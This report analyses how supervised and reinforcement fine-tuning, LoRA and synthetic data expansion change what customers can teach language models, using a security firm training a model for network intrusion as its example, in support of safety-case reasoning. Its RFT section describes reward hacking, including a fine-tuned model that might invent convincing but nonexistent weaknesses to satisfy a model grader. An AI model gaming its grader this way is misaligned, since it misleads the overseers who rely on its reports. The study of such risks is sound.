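The medium budget is enough for substantial RFT. At 16 attempts per exercise, 44,000 attempts would take Kimi-K3.1-Pro through about 2,700 exercises once, and the smaller gpt-oss-120b could go through the same exercises dozens of times. The firm has too little data to spend the whole medium budget on SFT. It would need 16 times as many records for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and about 680 times as many for gpt-oss-120b.

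With the large budget, a customer could buy an amount of SFT approaching the scale of pre-training, but no customer owns trillions of tokens of specialised text. A sensible customer would therefore spend most of the money on experts, realistic exercises, laboratory work and many experimental runs. The attacker in Magic's safety policy has $1 million for computing, which is at the lower end of this budget.

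### What data customers own

A customer with a small budget, such as a student, a hobbyist or a single employee, can train a model on textbooks, published papers, public security exercises and answers written by other models. Most of this material is likely to overlap with the model's pre-training data. Turning it into training examples takes little effort, since Microsoft offers a tool that generates them from uploaded documents.

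The security firm belongs in the middle, along with university laboratories and small biotechnology companies. Such customers may own thousands of private records that no model has been trained on, such as reports on clients' networks, laboratory notebooks, results of failed experiments and senior staff's corrections to junior colleagues' work. They also have people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some of their records can serve as RFT tasks because the outcome is known.

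Drug companies, large security vendors and government agencies could afford the large budget. A drug company may have decades of experimental results and can run new experiments to grade a model's proposals. A security vendor may collect data from millions of its customers' computers. At least one business outside the AI laboratories has already undertaken a substantial project of this kind. Harvey, a legal software company, worked with the research team at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, to train the open-weight model Kimi K3 for long legal tasks. Harvey had earlier worked with OpenAI on a custom-trained model for researching case law.

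Richer customers don't always have better training data. A small laboratory that studies an unusual organism may hold records that a much richer customer couldn't buy. A malicious group with millions of dollars could rent all the computing in the table above, but it would still have to commission, collect or steal the private records that the security firm gets from its everyday work.

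## What does supervised fine-tuning add to a model's knowledge?

SFT trains a model to predict the text of the customer's examples, one token at a time. Training reduces the next-token loss, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token i | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half adds 1 bit to the sum, and a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. After each batch of examples, training changes the weights slightly so that the model gives those tokens higher probabilities.

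These small changes add up fastest where the examples resemble one another. If the security firm trains a model on 1,000 reports with the same headings and dry style, all 1,000 shift the weights in much the same direction. The model could already write headings, so it only has to learn to prefer these. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite LIMA, a pre-trained model that became a competitive assistant after fine-tuning on 1,000 good examples.

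If a fact appears in only one of 1,000 reports, training on that report makes one small change to the model, which training on the other 999 may partly undo. The model also learns to predict the fact only after the words that came before it in the report. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", which researchers call the reversal curse. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) say in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it.

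### New facts and false answers

Gekhman and colleagues studied what happens when SFT examples contain facts that a model doesn't know. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, thousands of short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation, and counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

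The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, but its answers to other questions had got worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

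Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model had begun to hallucinate, or present false answers as true. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later evidence that this happens partly because names a model has just learned become more likely to appear in unrelated answers.

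Training on facts that the model already got right some of the time was the most useful. It brought overall accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on facts the model always got right. This looks like elicitation, since the training made existing knowledge more reliable.

The study used one model and short answers, and it measured the damage to old knowledge, not whether the model could use the new facts. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested that in *FineTuneBench*, through the fine-tuning APIs that customers were using at the time. They trained three OpenAI models and two Google models on recent news and on invented people. Google's models learned almost nothing. The OpenAI models could repeat almost every answer after up to 30 passes through the training data, but on reworded questions about the invented people, GPT-4o mini got 89% right and GPT-4o got 19%. No model got significantly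 better at comparing two of these people, for example by weight.

One fine-tuned model learned that the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, and then gave the same answer when asked about that date in 2030. It had learned to give that answer to a certain kind of question without learning what the answer was about.

These results date from 2024, and both teams trained on short answers with no explanation. The results show that this method teaches facts poorly, but later work has found much better methods.

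### What LoRA limits

Because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, it might seem to limit how much a customer can teach a model. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. To each matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones (here without a scaling constant):

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W. The rank limits how many independent changes the added matrices, known as an adapter, can make to what W does.

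*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model. Some training runs used billions of tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, and others used much smaller sets of questions with answers. The table gives the best scores on tests of programming and school mathematics.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
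|---|---|---|
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning only on the large datasets. On the smaller ones, which are about the size of the firm's 100 million tokens, it matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Lower ranks did worse on programming, and at rank 16 LoRA scored only 35.8% after four passes through the questions and answers.

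LoRA also tended to preserve more of the model's other abilities. After training on the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on tests of common sense and science, compared with 50.9% for a rank-64 LoRA version. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods learn the task equally well. Complex work also draws on general abilities, so a customer may get a more useful specialized model from LoRA.

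Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the adapter covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the information in the data. The experiments used ranks from 1 to 512 on newer Llama and Qwen models. The company used estimates of about 2 bits of storage per trained weight and at most about 1 bit of information per token of text.

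By these estimates, memorising the firm's 100 million tokens would take up to 100 million bits. A rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million weights and could hold 175 million bits. The 20 billion tokens of code used by Biderman and colleagues contain up to 20 billion bits, about 14 times the capacity of a rank-256 adapter on a model of that size.

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it benefits from this conclusion. But Tan, Du and Feng (2026) reached a similar estimate of storage in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* using a different method. They trained adapters on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. The adapters on their small test model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters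 of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

A safety case therefore can't rely on LoRA to stop the firm's model from learning what is in its records. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found a limit on how much LoRA can learn, but a customer who can choose a higher rank can raise that limit. Wu and colleagues' poor results may partly reflect the services' settings, since OpenAI didn't disclose its training method and the researchers left most settings at their defaults.

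### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Yang and colleagues showed that a language model can write the hundreds of varied statements that a model may need to learn a fact, so a customer may be able to teach the fact with only one document that mentions it.

The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote new passages about how pairs and groups of three were related. The new passages came to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these passages, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts without letting it consult those texts.

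The model's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2% and was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Training on the original texts alone made the model worse. Simple paraphrases helped much less than passages about relationships, so the variety of the text mattered as well as the amount.

Yang and colleagues explain this by treating knowledge as a network of relations. If one passage connects A to B and another connects B to C, a model trained on both may still miss the connection between A and C. A new passage can state it outright. In their mathematical model, the share of all relations known after t new passages is approximately

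s + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

The original documents state a share s of the relations, and a further share C can be deduced from them. μₖ is the fraction of the deducible relations that each new passage has a chance aₖ of covering, since some are easier to reach than others. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at s + C. Rewriting can therefore bring out everything the documents imply, but it can't add a fact that is missing from both the documents and the model doing the rewriting.

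This weakens the argument that customers have too little data to teach a model much. They still need enough distinct facts, but they can pay to generate text that repeats them. At Tinker's prices for gpt-oss-120b, generating 455 million tokens would cost about $380 and training on them once about $340, excluding the charge for reading the source documents. Expanding the security firm's records by the same factor of 350 would produce 35 billion tokens and cost about $55,000, slightly more than the medium budget.

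Later methods have improved on these results. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model devise its own ways of studying each document. Models with 8 billion parameters then answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models also need less rewritten text. To match a model that could look up the documents but hadn't been trained on them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813 times as many tokens as the originals contained, and a 14-billion-parameter model needed 102 times as many. Customers can now train far larger models. If the trend continues, those models could learn a small set of records from less rewritten text than these experiments suggest, but Han and colleagues didn't test any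 models that large.

### Training compared with looking things up

A customer can have a model use a document without training on it, either by pasting it into the prompt or by putting all their documents in a search index and letting software add the relevant passages to each prompt. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) was an early comparison of fine-tuning with RAG, and Han and colleagues cite it among the studies in which retrieval was hard to beat.

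Yang and colleagues made the comparison on their 4,609 questions. They gave the GPT models the right article, but the Llama models had to search for the right passages.

| Model | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the rewritten texts | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Training improved Llama's score about 80% as much as retrieval did. When Llama could also search the documents, training added only about 2 points. A customer with these documents would have got far better results by giving them to GPT-4 than by training the smaller model.

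Han and colleagues have since used training to slightly outperform retrieval. They found that scores from earlier ways of rewriting documents levelled off below those from retrieval, even with 700 million tokens. They then combined rewritten documents with questions whose answers included a short explanation. A Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 67.0% without access to the documents during the test, while the untrained model scored about 65% with retrieval. A refined version of the method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. Across all six, training and retrieval together scored 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than retrieval alone.

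For a safety case, the fair comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the original model given the same documents. If they do equally well, fine-tuning has added little to what the customer already had, even if both do better than the developer's tests suggested. In that case, the extra ability comes from the documents, so the developer can't remove it by withdrawing fine-tuning. The developer also can't measure the effect of the customer's private records unless the customer shares them.

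These tests may favor retrieval, though. Each question Yang and colleagues asked named the article it was about, and the search placed that article among the top eight results 99.6% of the time. An employee of the firm facing an unfamiliar network may not know which of 2,000 old engagements to look up, and the useful lesson may be a pattern across hundreds of them. Training might help more in such a case. But these experiments tested whether models could answer questions about documents, not whether they could break into a network.

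### When examples should raise skill

Fine-tuning can add much to a model's knowledge only if the data contains enough that is new to the model. Millions of pages of a firm's reports could add little if they mostly apply well-known methods to different clients. The data must also present each important idea many times and in different forms, which a customer can achieve by rewriting its documents.

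A model learns more from examples that show the reasoning as well as the result. When Han and colleagues removed the explanations from their answers, the model trained on those answers did poorly. Notes on why a tester suspected an account and what else they tried teach a model more than a report that names the weak password, but many firms keep only the report.

The examples should also come from someone better at the task than the model. Minimizing next-token loss trains the model to imitate its examples, so weaker work can teach it to copy mistakes. Burns and colleagues got GPT-4 to outperform its weaker teacher, but they attributed this to abilities GPT-4 already had. As commercial models improve, fewer customers will employ people who can teach the models something new.

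The security firm's best testers may still be ahead of gpt-oss-120b, and their notes could then improve it.

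## What does reinforcement fine-tuning add beyond supervised tuning?

Customers of OpenAI's RFT service uploaded tasks and a grader, which could be a program or another language model. The model attempted the tasks, the grader scored the attempts, and the service used the scores to update the model's weights. This cycle repeated until the tasks ran out or the customer stopped the job.

Take one of the security firm's practice networks. The model makes eight attempts to break in, of which two succeed and score 1, and six fail and score 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the scores of the whole group:

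advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. The updated model then makes new attempts at the next network.

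### Tasks without worked answers

An SFT example has to contain a good answer, but for RFT the customer only has to recognise one, which is often much easier. For example, the firm can hide a file in a practice network and check whether the model retrieved it, even if none of its staff knows the quickest way in. Researchers call a reliable check that is easy to run a "verifier", and they call training with one "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

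*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as imitating experts and reinforcement learning as learning from the model's own output. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model has no demonstrator to imitate, so if the model finds a better method than the firm's staff use, the grader rewards that method.

Programs that learned Go and Atari games by reinforcement have beaten human players. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why language models may not make similar gains. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program. It also starts from pre-training, which makes sensible attempts likely and unusual ones rare. The model therefore mostly practises methods it was already likely to use.

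### What a grade can teach

A pass-or-fail grade carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average grade carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5%, and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. In the firm's earlier example of 1,000 exercises with 16 attempts each, the grades carry at most 16,000 bits. Worked answers to the same exercises totaled 20 million tokens and, at up to 1 bit per token, could carry over a thousand times as much. Partial credit raises the limit a little, since a grade with five possible values can carry up to 2.3 bits. The model may also learn from the output of tools it uses during an attempt, so these limits apply only to what it learns from the grades.

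RFT is therefore a poor way to teach facts. But *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits can be enough to unlock an ability the model already has.

Tasks the model never solves are a harder limit. When all eight attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. The same is true when all eight succeed. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 7.7% of the time. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled eight attempts at each of 100 training problems of mixed difficulty, and the model got all eight right or all eight wrong on 27 of them.

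*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the unsolved tasks are also the ones for which the model most needs new ways of reasoning. Its title names one remedy, a curriculum, which normally means training on easier tasks before harder ones.

Another remedy is to learn from failure alone. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored each failure −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model was pushed away from the methods it had tried even when every attempt at a problem failed. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts increased the share of test problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts. Common algorithms can't learn from problems the model never solves, but developers shouldn't assume that this limit applies to every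 algorithm.

The grader can also be flawed. OpenAI warns customers that a model may learn to score highly without being correct, which researchers call reward hacking. The company advises against tasks whose answers a model can guess, because a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasoning behind it.

In a small test, Chaudhry trained a model with a poor grader that rewarded any finished attempt stating an answer, right or wrong. The share of attempts with a clearly marked answer rose from 77% to 99%. Average accuracy over repeated attempts rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, plausibly because more attempts ended in a readable answer. But when the model always chose its most likely next token, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. Although this was a single training run, it illustrates how a score can rise through presentation alone.

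If the security firm used a language model to grade written reports, its fine-tuned model might learn to describe convincing weaknesses that didn't exist. Success would be harder to fake if the task were to retrieve a hidden file. A developer who monitors customers' training jobs therefore shouldn't treat a rising training score as proof that the model is becoming more skilled.

### New ability, or rare successes made common?

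Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement training, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. If training had created new ability, the trained model should still have been ahead when both had many attempts. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and also Llama-3.1-8B.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

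| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by 5 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, another trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model could solve 19 problems given many attempts. The model before this training could solve the same 19 and four more.

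A model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes reach the right number by accident, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the untrained model's rarest successes on school mathematics. For 24 of 25 such questions, at least one attempt used sound reasoning.

Researchers concluded that reinforcement training makes a model better at choosing solutions it could already produce, an effect usually called sharpening. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions passed on new ability from that model and raised the success rate no matter how many attempts were allowed.

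Later experiments mostly repeat the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through training on school mathematics. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on a single attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% over 256 attempts. They interpret this as sharpening because the model could already solve nearly everything at the start. By Yue and colleagues' test, though, the rise over 256 attempts would count as a small expansion.

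Chen and colleagues object that totals like these hide both gains and losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and followed the test problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could once solve. Most of the loss came from continuing to train on problems the model had already mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, the single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score over 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

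A version of the training that concentrated on unsolved problems avoided the loss. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model scored within half a point of the original on three benchmarks. It scored 10 points higher on AIME 2025, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30, which is weak evidence of new ability. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail every time in about 60% of such runs.

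Other researchers think most experiments are too short, or use tasks that are too familiar, to reveal new ability. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they believe a model can learn new solutions if it is given novel tasks and enough training time. The survey describes the dispute as unresolved. It suggests that training improves a model's performance on tasks where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability.

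Customers may not be able to afford the long training runs. The runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used 3,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Even at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for the older H100, the longest would cost $300,000, six times the medium budget.

### Tasks with many steps

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement training can build new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Combining skills matters more in long tasks, where a model has to act, look at the result and act again.

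Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. On a single attempt, the original model did slightly better, scoring 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. The gain therefore appeared only with repeated attempts, which is the opposite of sharpening.

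The trained model gained five correct answers and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Zhai and colleagues also found that training had mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a broader advantage. They tested models on programming, tool use, database queries and a simple grid game, and the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. With only a few turns per attempt, their lead shrank and sometimes reversed.

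The researchers then put the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and found that the training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those in the game. After they inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such a mistake, the trained version finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

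Recovery matters so much because the risk of getting stuck compounds over a long job. Suppose a job has 40 stages, and the model has a 20% chance of getting permanently stuck at each. It finishes with probability 0.8⁴⁰, or about once in 7,500 attempts. If training reduces the chance of getting stuck to 5%, it finishes about once in eight. Before training, the model could do any single stage but would almost never finish the whole job. A developer who tested only short tasks would see a modest gain in reliability and miss the much larger gain on long ones.

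### Twelve attempts or one

Whether sharpening makes a model more dangerous depends on how many attempts its user can afford. Say the untrained model has a 5% chance of breaking into any of the firm's practice networks on each independent attempt. Its pass@12 is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If training lifts the single-attempt rate to 46%, someone who gets only one attempt is about nine times as likely to succeed as before. But someone who could try twelve times without penalty already had a 46% chance of succeeding with the untrained model, so a single attempt with the trained model doesn't improve their chances.

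They could also give the trained model twelve attempts, for which the two accounts of reinforcement training predict different results. In the extreme case of sharpening, the trained model always breaks into 46% of the networks and never into the rest, so twelve attempts still succeed 46% of the time and training has added nothing for this person. If the model instead has a 46% chance against every network, twelve attempts will almost always succeed. Real results fall in between. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the model's score after 150 steps of training rose from 25.1% with one attempt to 68.3% with 256, which was no higher than the untrained model's score with 256 attempts.

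Retrying makes up for a low success rate only if failures have no consequences and the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An intruder whose failed attempt sets off an alarm may not get another. Someone without the expertise to judge a laboratory protocol can't pick the one good answer out of twelve. For such users, making a model's rare successes common is almost as useful as giving it a new ability.

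In an inability argument, c(M) should therefore reflect the number of retries available to the attacker under consideration. If a developer gave the model only one attempt per task before fine-tuning and recorded 5%, the fine-tuned model's 46% will far exceed the reported ability. Recording pass@12 would have covered that gain in advance, but not the gain on jobs too long for twelve attempts to help.

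### The two methods on the same tasks

Chaudhry directly compared supervised and reinforcement training. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used LoRA, the same counting problems and the same verifier. In the main sets of 100 problems, both also had the same budget of 19,200 attempts. The supervised method fine-tuned the model only on its correct attempts, while GRPO, the reinforcement method, used both correct and incorrect ones.

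On 300 test problems, the untrained model scored 67.3%. After training on mixed problems, the supervised version scored 69.6% and the GRPO version 78.8%. On easy problems the scores were 65.9% and 74.3%, even though GRPO trained on only about a quarter as many tokens. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for each supervised version and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the supervised versions probably doesn't explain the gap.

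Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems, where training on the mixed set doubled the score from 29% to 58%. The supervised versions didn't improve on these problems. Their training data came mostly from easy problems because those were the ones the original model got right. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts in the mixed set were on hard problems. Collecting new attempts from the model as it improved, over three rounds, recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead. But with 64 attempts, the original model could solve 98.0% of a sample of the problems and the GRPO versions about 96%, so here too the gain was in reliability.

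That experiment used one artificial task and one small model, and its supervised method had no expert answers to learn from. Zhai and colleagues did provide them, training one copy of their model on 200 worked examples of searches, built from human annotations, and another by reinforcement on the same 200 questions. The supervised copy solved 73 of 100 two-step questions within 64 attempts each, fewer than the 77 the model solved before fine-tuning. The reinforcement copy solved nine questions that the supervised copy didn't, while the reverse happened once, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

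The supervised copy had become rigid, trying about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 for the reinforcement copy. But the two copies' training had only the questions in common. The reinforcement copy practised on roughly 16,000 attempts, which took far more computing than training on the supervised copy's 200 examples.

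The best method therefore depends on what the customer has to train with. If its testers know things the model doesn't, the model can learn more from their notes than from grades. If the customer has only a large set of exercises and a reliable way to check the answers, the model is likely to learn more from them through RFT than through supervised tuning.

### What customers reported

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that OpenAI began offering RFT as a research programme in December 2024. When OpenAI opened RFT to verified organisations, it published early customers' results, which VentureBeat summarised. All figures below are vendor-reported.

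| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | Tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians' baseline |
| Harvey | Finding citations in legal documents | 20% improvement in F1, a combined measure of missed and false results |
| Runloop | Writing code for the payment service Stripe | 12% improvement |
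| Milo | Complex scheduling | 25-point gain in correctness |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 up from 86% to 90% |

OpenAI chose which customers to feature, and VentureBeat's summary gives no test sizes. It also doesn't say whether the model without fine-tuning got equally good prompts or repeated attempts, so the results don't establish how much of the gain was new skill. Ambience's result is the most relevant to whether a model can surpass its demonstrators, because it compares the model with physicians. Runloop's grader checked the syntax of the code, so some of its gain may have come from better formatting.

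VentureBeat noted that the successful projects tended to have clearly defined tasks, structured output and reliable grading. Several also made a small model competitive with larger ones. For example, Harvey's version of o4-mini matched GPT-4o's accuracy and ran faster, so a law firm that already used GPT-4o would have gained speed but no new ability.

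## What has legitimate adaptation achieved in medicine, chemistry and biology?

Many companies and universities have fine-tuned language models for medicine, chemistry and biology. These teams had skilled staff, good data and strong incentives to succeed, so their results are evidence of how much fine-tuning can improve a model. If a well-equipped laboratory could make a model only slightly better at chemistry, a malicious customer with worse data would probably not improve it much more.

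This inference can be wrong in either direction. It may understate the worst case because most of the published projects started from models far weaker than those customers can train today. Han and colleagues found that larger models needed a smaller amount of rewritten text to learn documents, so a model might now learn more from the same data. The teams also had no harmful aim, and a customer who wanted a dangerous skill would choose different data and tests.

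Published results may also overstate what training adds, because teams are more likely to publish successes. Suppose twenty teams each fine-tune a model, none of the models improves, and each team's measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. The largest measured gain will still be nearly 4 points on average. Some successes also depend on a weak baseline, such as an older model or one that nobody prompted carefully.

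### Medical models against their own bases

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten medical models and added questions about doctors' notes. The base models were versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the medical models were further trained on public medical articles, clinical guidelines or exam questions.

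The researchers gave each model the prompt that suited it best. When the prompt included three worked examples, they usually tried 110 combinations of format and examples for each model and kept the best. They counted a difference as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant.

| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
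| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Doctors' notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Doctors' notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models on similar questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Doctors' notes, after fine-tuning both models on similar questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

In the first four rows, the medical models lost at least as often as they won. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the same models, but chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty. On medical knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For one pair of models, the two best prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

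The medical models did better after the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on questions like those in the test. They then lost no comparisons on medical knowledge, but led by only 1.6 percentage points on average. On doctors' notes, nearly every comparison was a tie.

Two medical models based on Llama-2-70B gained about 20 points on some of the tests with doctors' notes. Jeong and colleagues suspect these figures are too high, because the base model wasn't trained to follow instructions and may have failed to give a usable answer. When the prompts included examples, one of the two, Clinical-Camel-70B, did worse than its base on two of three tests. After fine-tuning on the tests' own training questions, neither medical model clearly beat its base on any of the eight tests. Much of the original gain therefore seems to come from eliciting abilities the base model already had.

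Medical models built on the newer Llama-3 tended to win less often after fine-tuning than those built on Llama-2, probably because newer general models have already been trained on much of the same public literature. The study is therefore weak evidence about a hospital or laboratory with private records, which the base model could not have been trained on. It also used only questions with fixed answers, which is a limited test of medical skill.

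### A chemistry model trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement training on chemistry problems produced much larger gains. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, which researchers at the non-profit FutureHouse made from Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. They used 640,730 problems covering 375 tasks, built largely from public databases of molecules and reactions. Every answer was a molecule or a reaction, which a program could check.

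They first trained the model to imitate shortened reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then trained seven copies with reinforcement learning, each on a different group of tasks, and used the copies' correct answers to train a single model. Finally, they trained that model with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together. This last stage took four days on 384 H100 chips. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the stage would have cost about $110,000, more than twice the medium budget.

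The resulting model outscored general models such as Claude and o1 in every category of open-answer problem. These included proposing a molecule with a given formula, changing a molecule to make it more or less soluble, and predicting what a reaction would produce. General models had done very poorly on some of these tasks, with R1 getting fewer than 1% right on many of them.

In one problem, ether0 had to work out the structure of a plant pigment from its formula and some background on the plant. It had apparently not learned the pigment's name, so it made one up, "Quercetin-C", after a related compound that it had learned. It then reasoned to the correct structure, while o3, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 failed.

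On multiple-choice questions about properties such as scent or solubility in water, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Only about 16,000 of its training problems were of this kind. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that a model can memorise the answers to such questions, whereas exploration helps with many open problems because they have several right answers. When the prompt included one example, however, ether0 outscored all the general models they tested.

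The comparison with human chemists is less impressive than it sounds. The human score was the average of four contractors, who could use drawing software but not reference databases or web searches. For some tasks, the grader was a model that predicted solubility or the result of a reaction, so a high score means that the answer was good according to that model's predictions. Training also encouraged molecules with undesirable features, so the researchers had to filter these out and adjust the reward.

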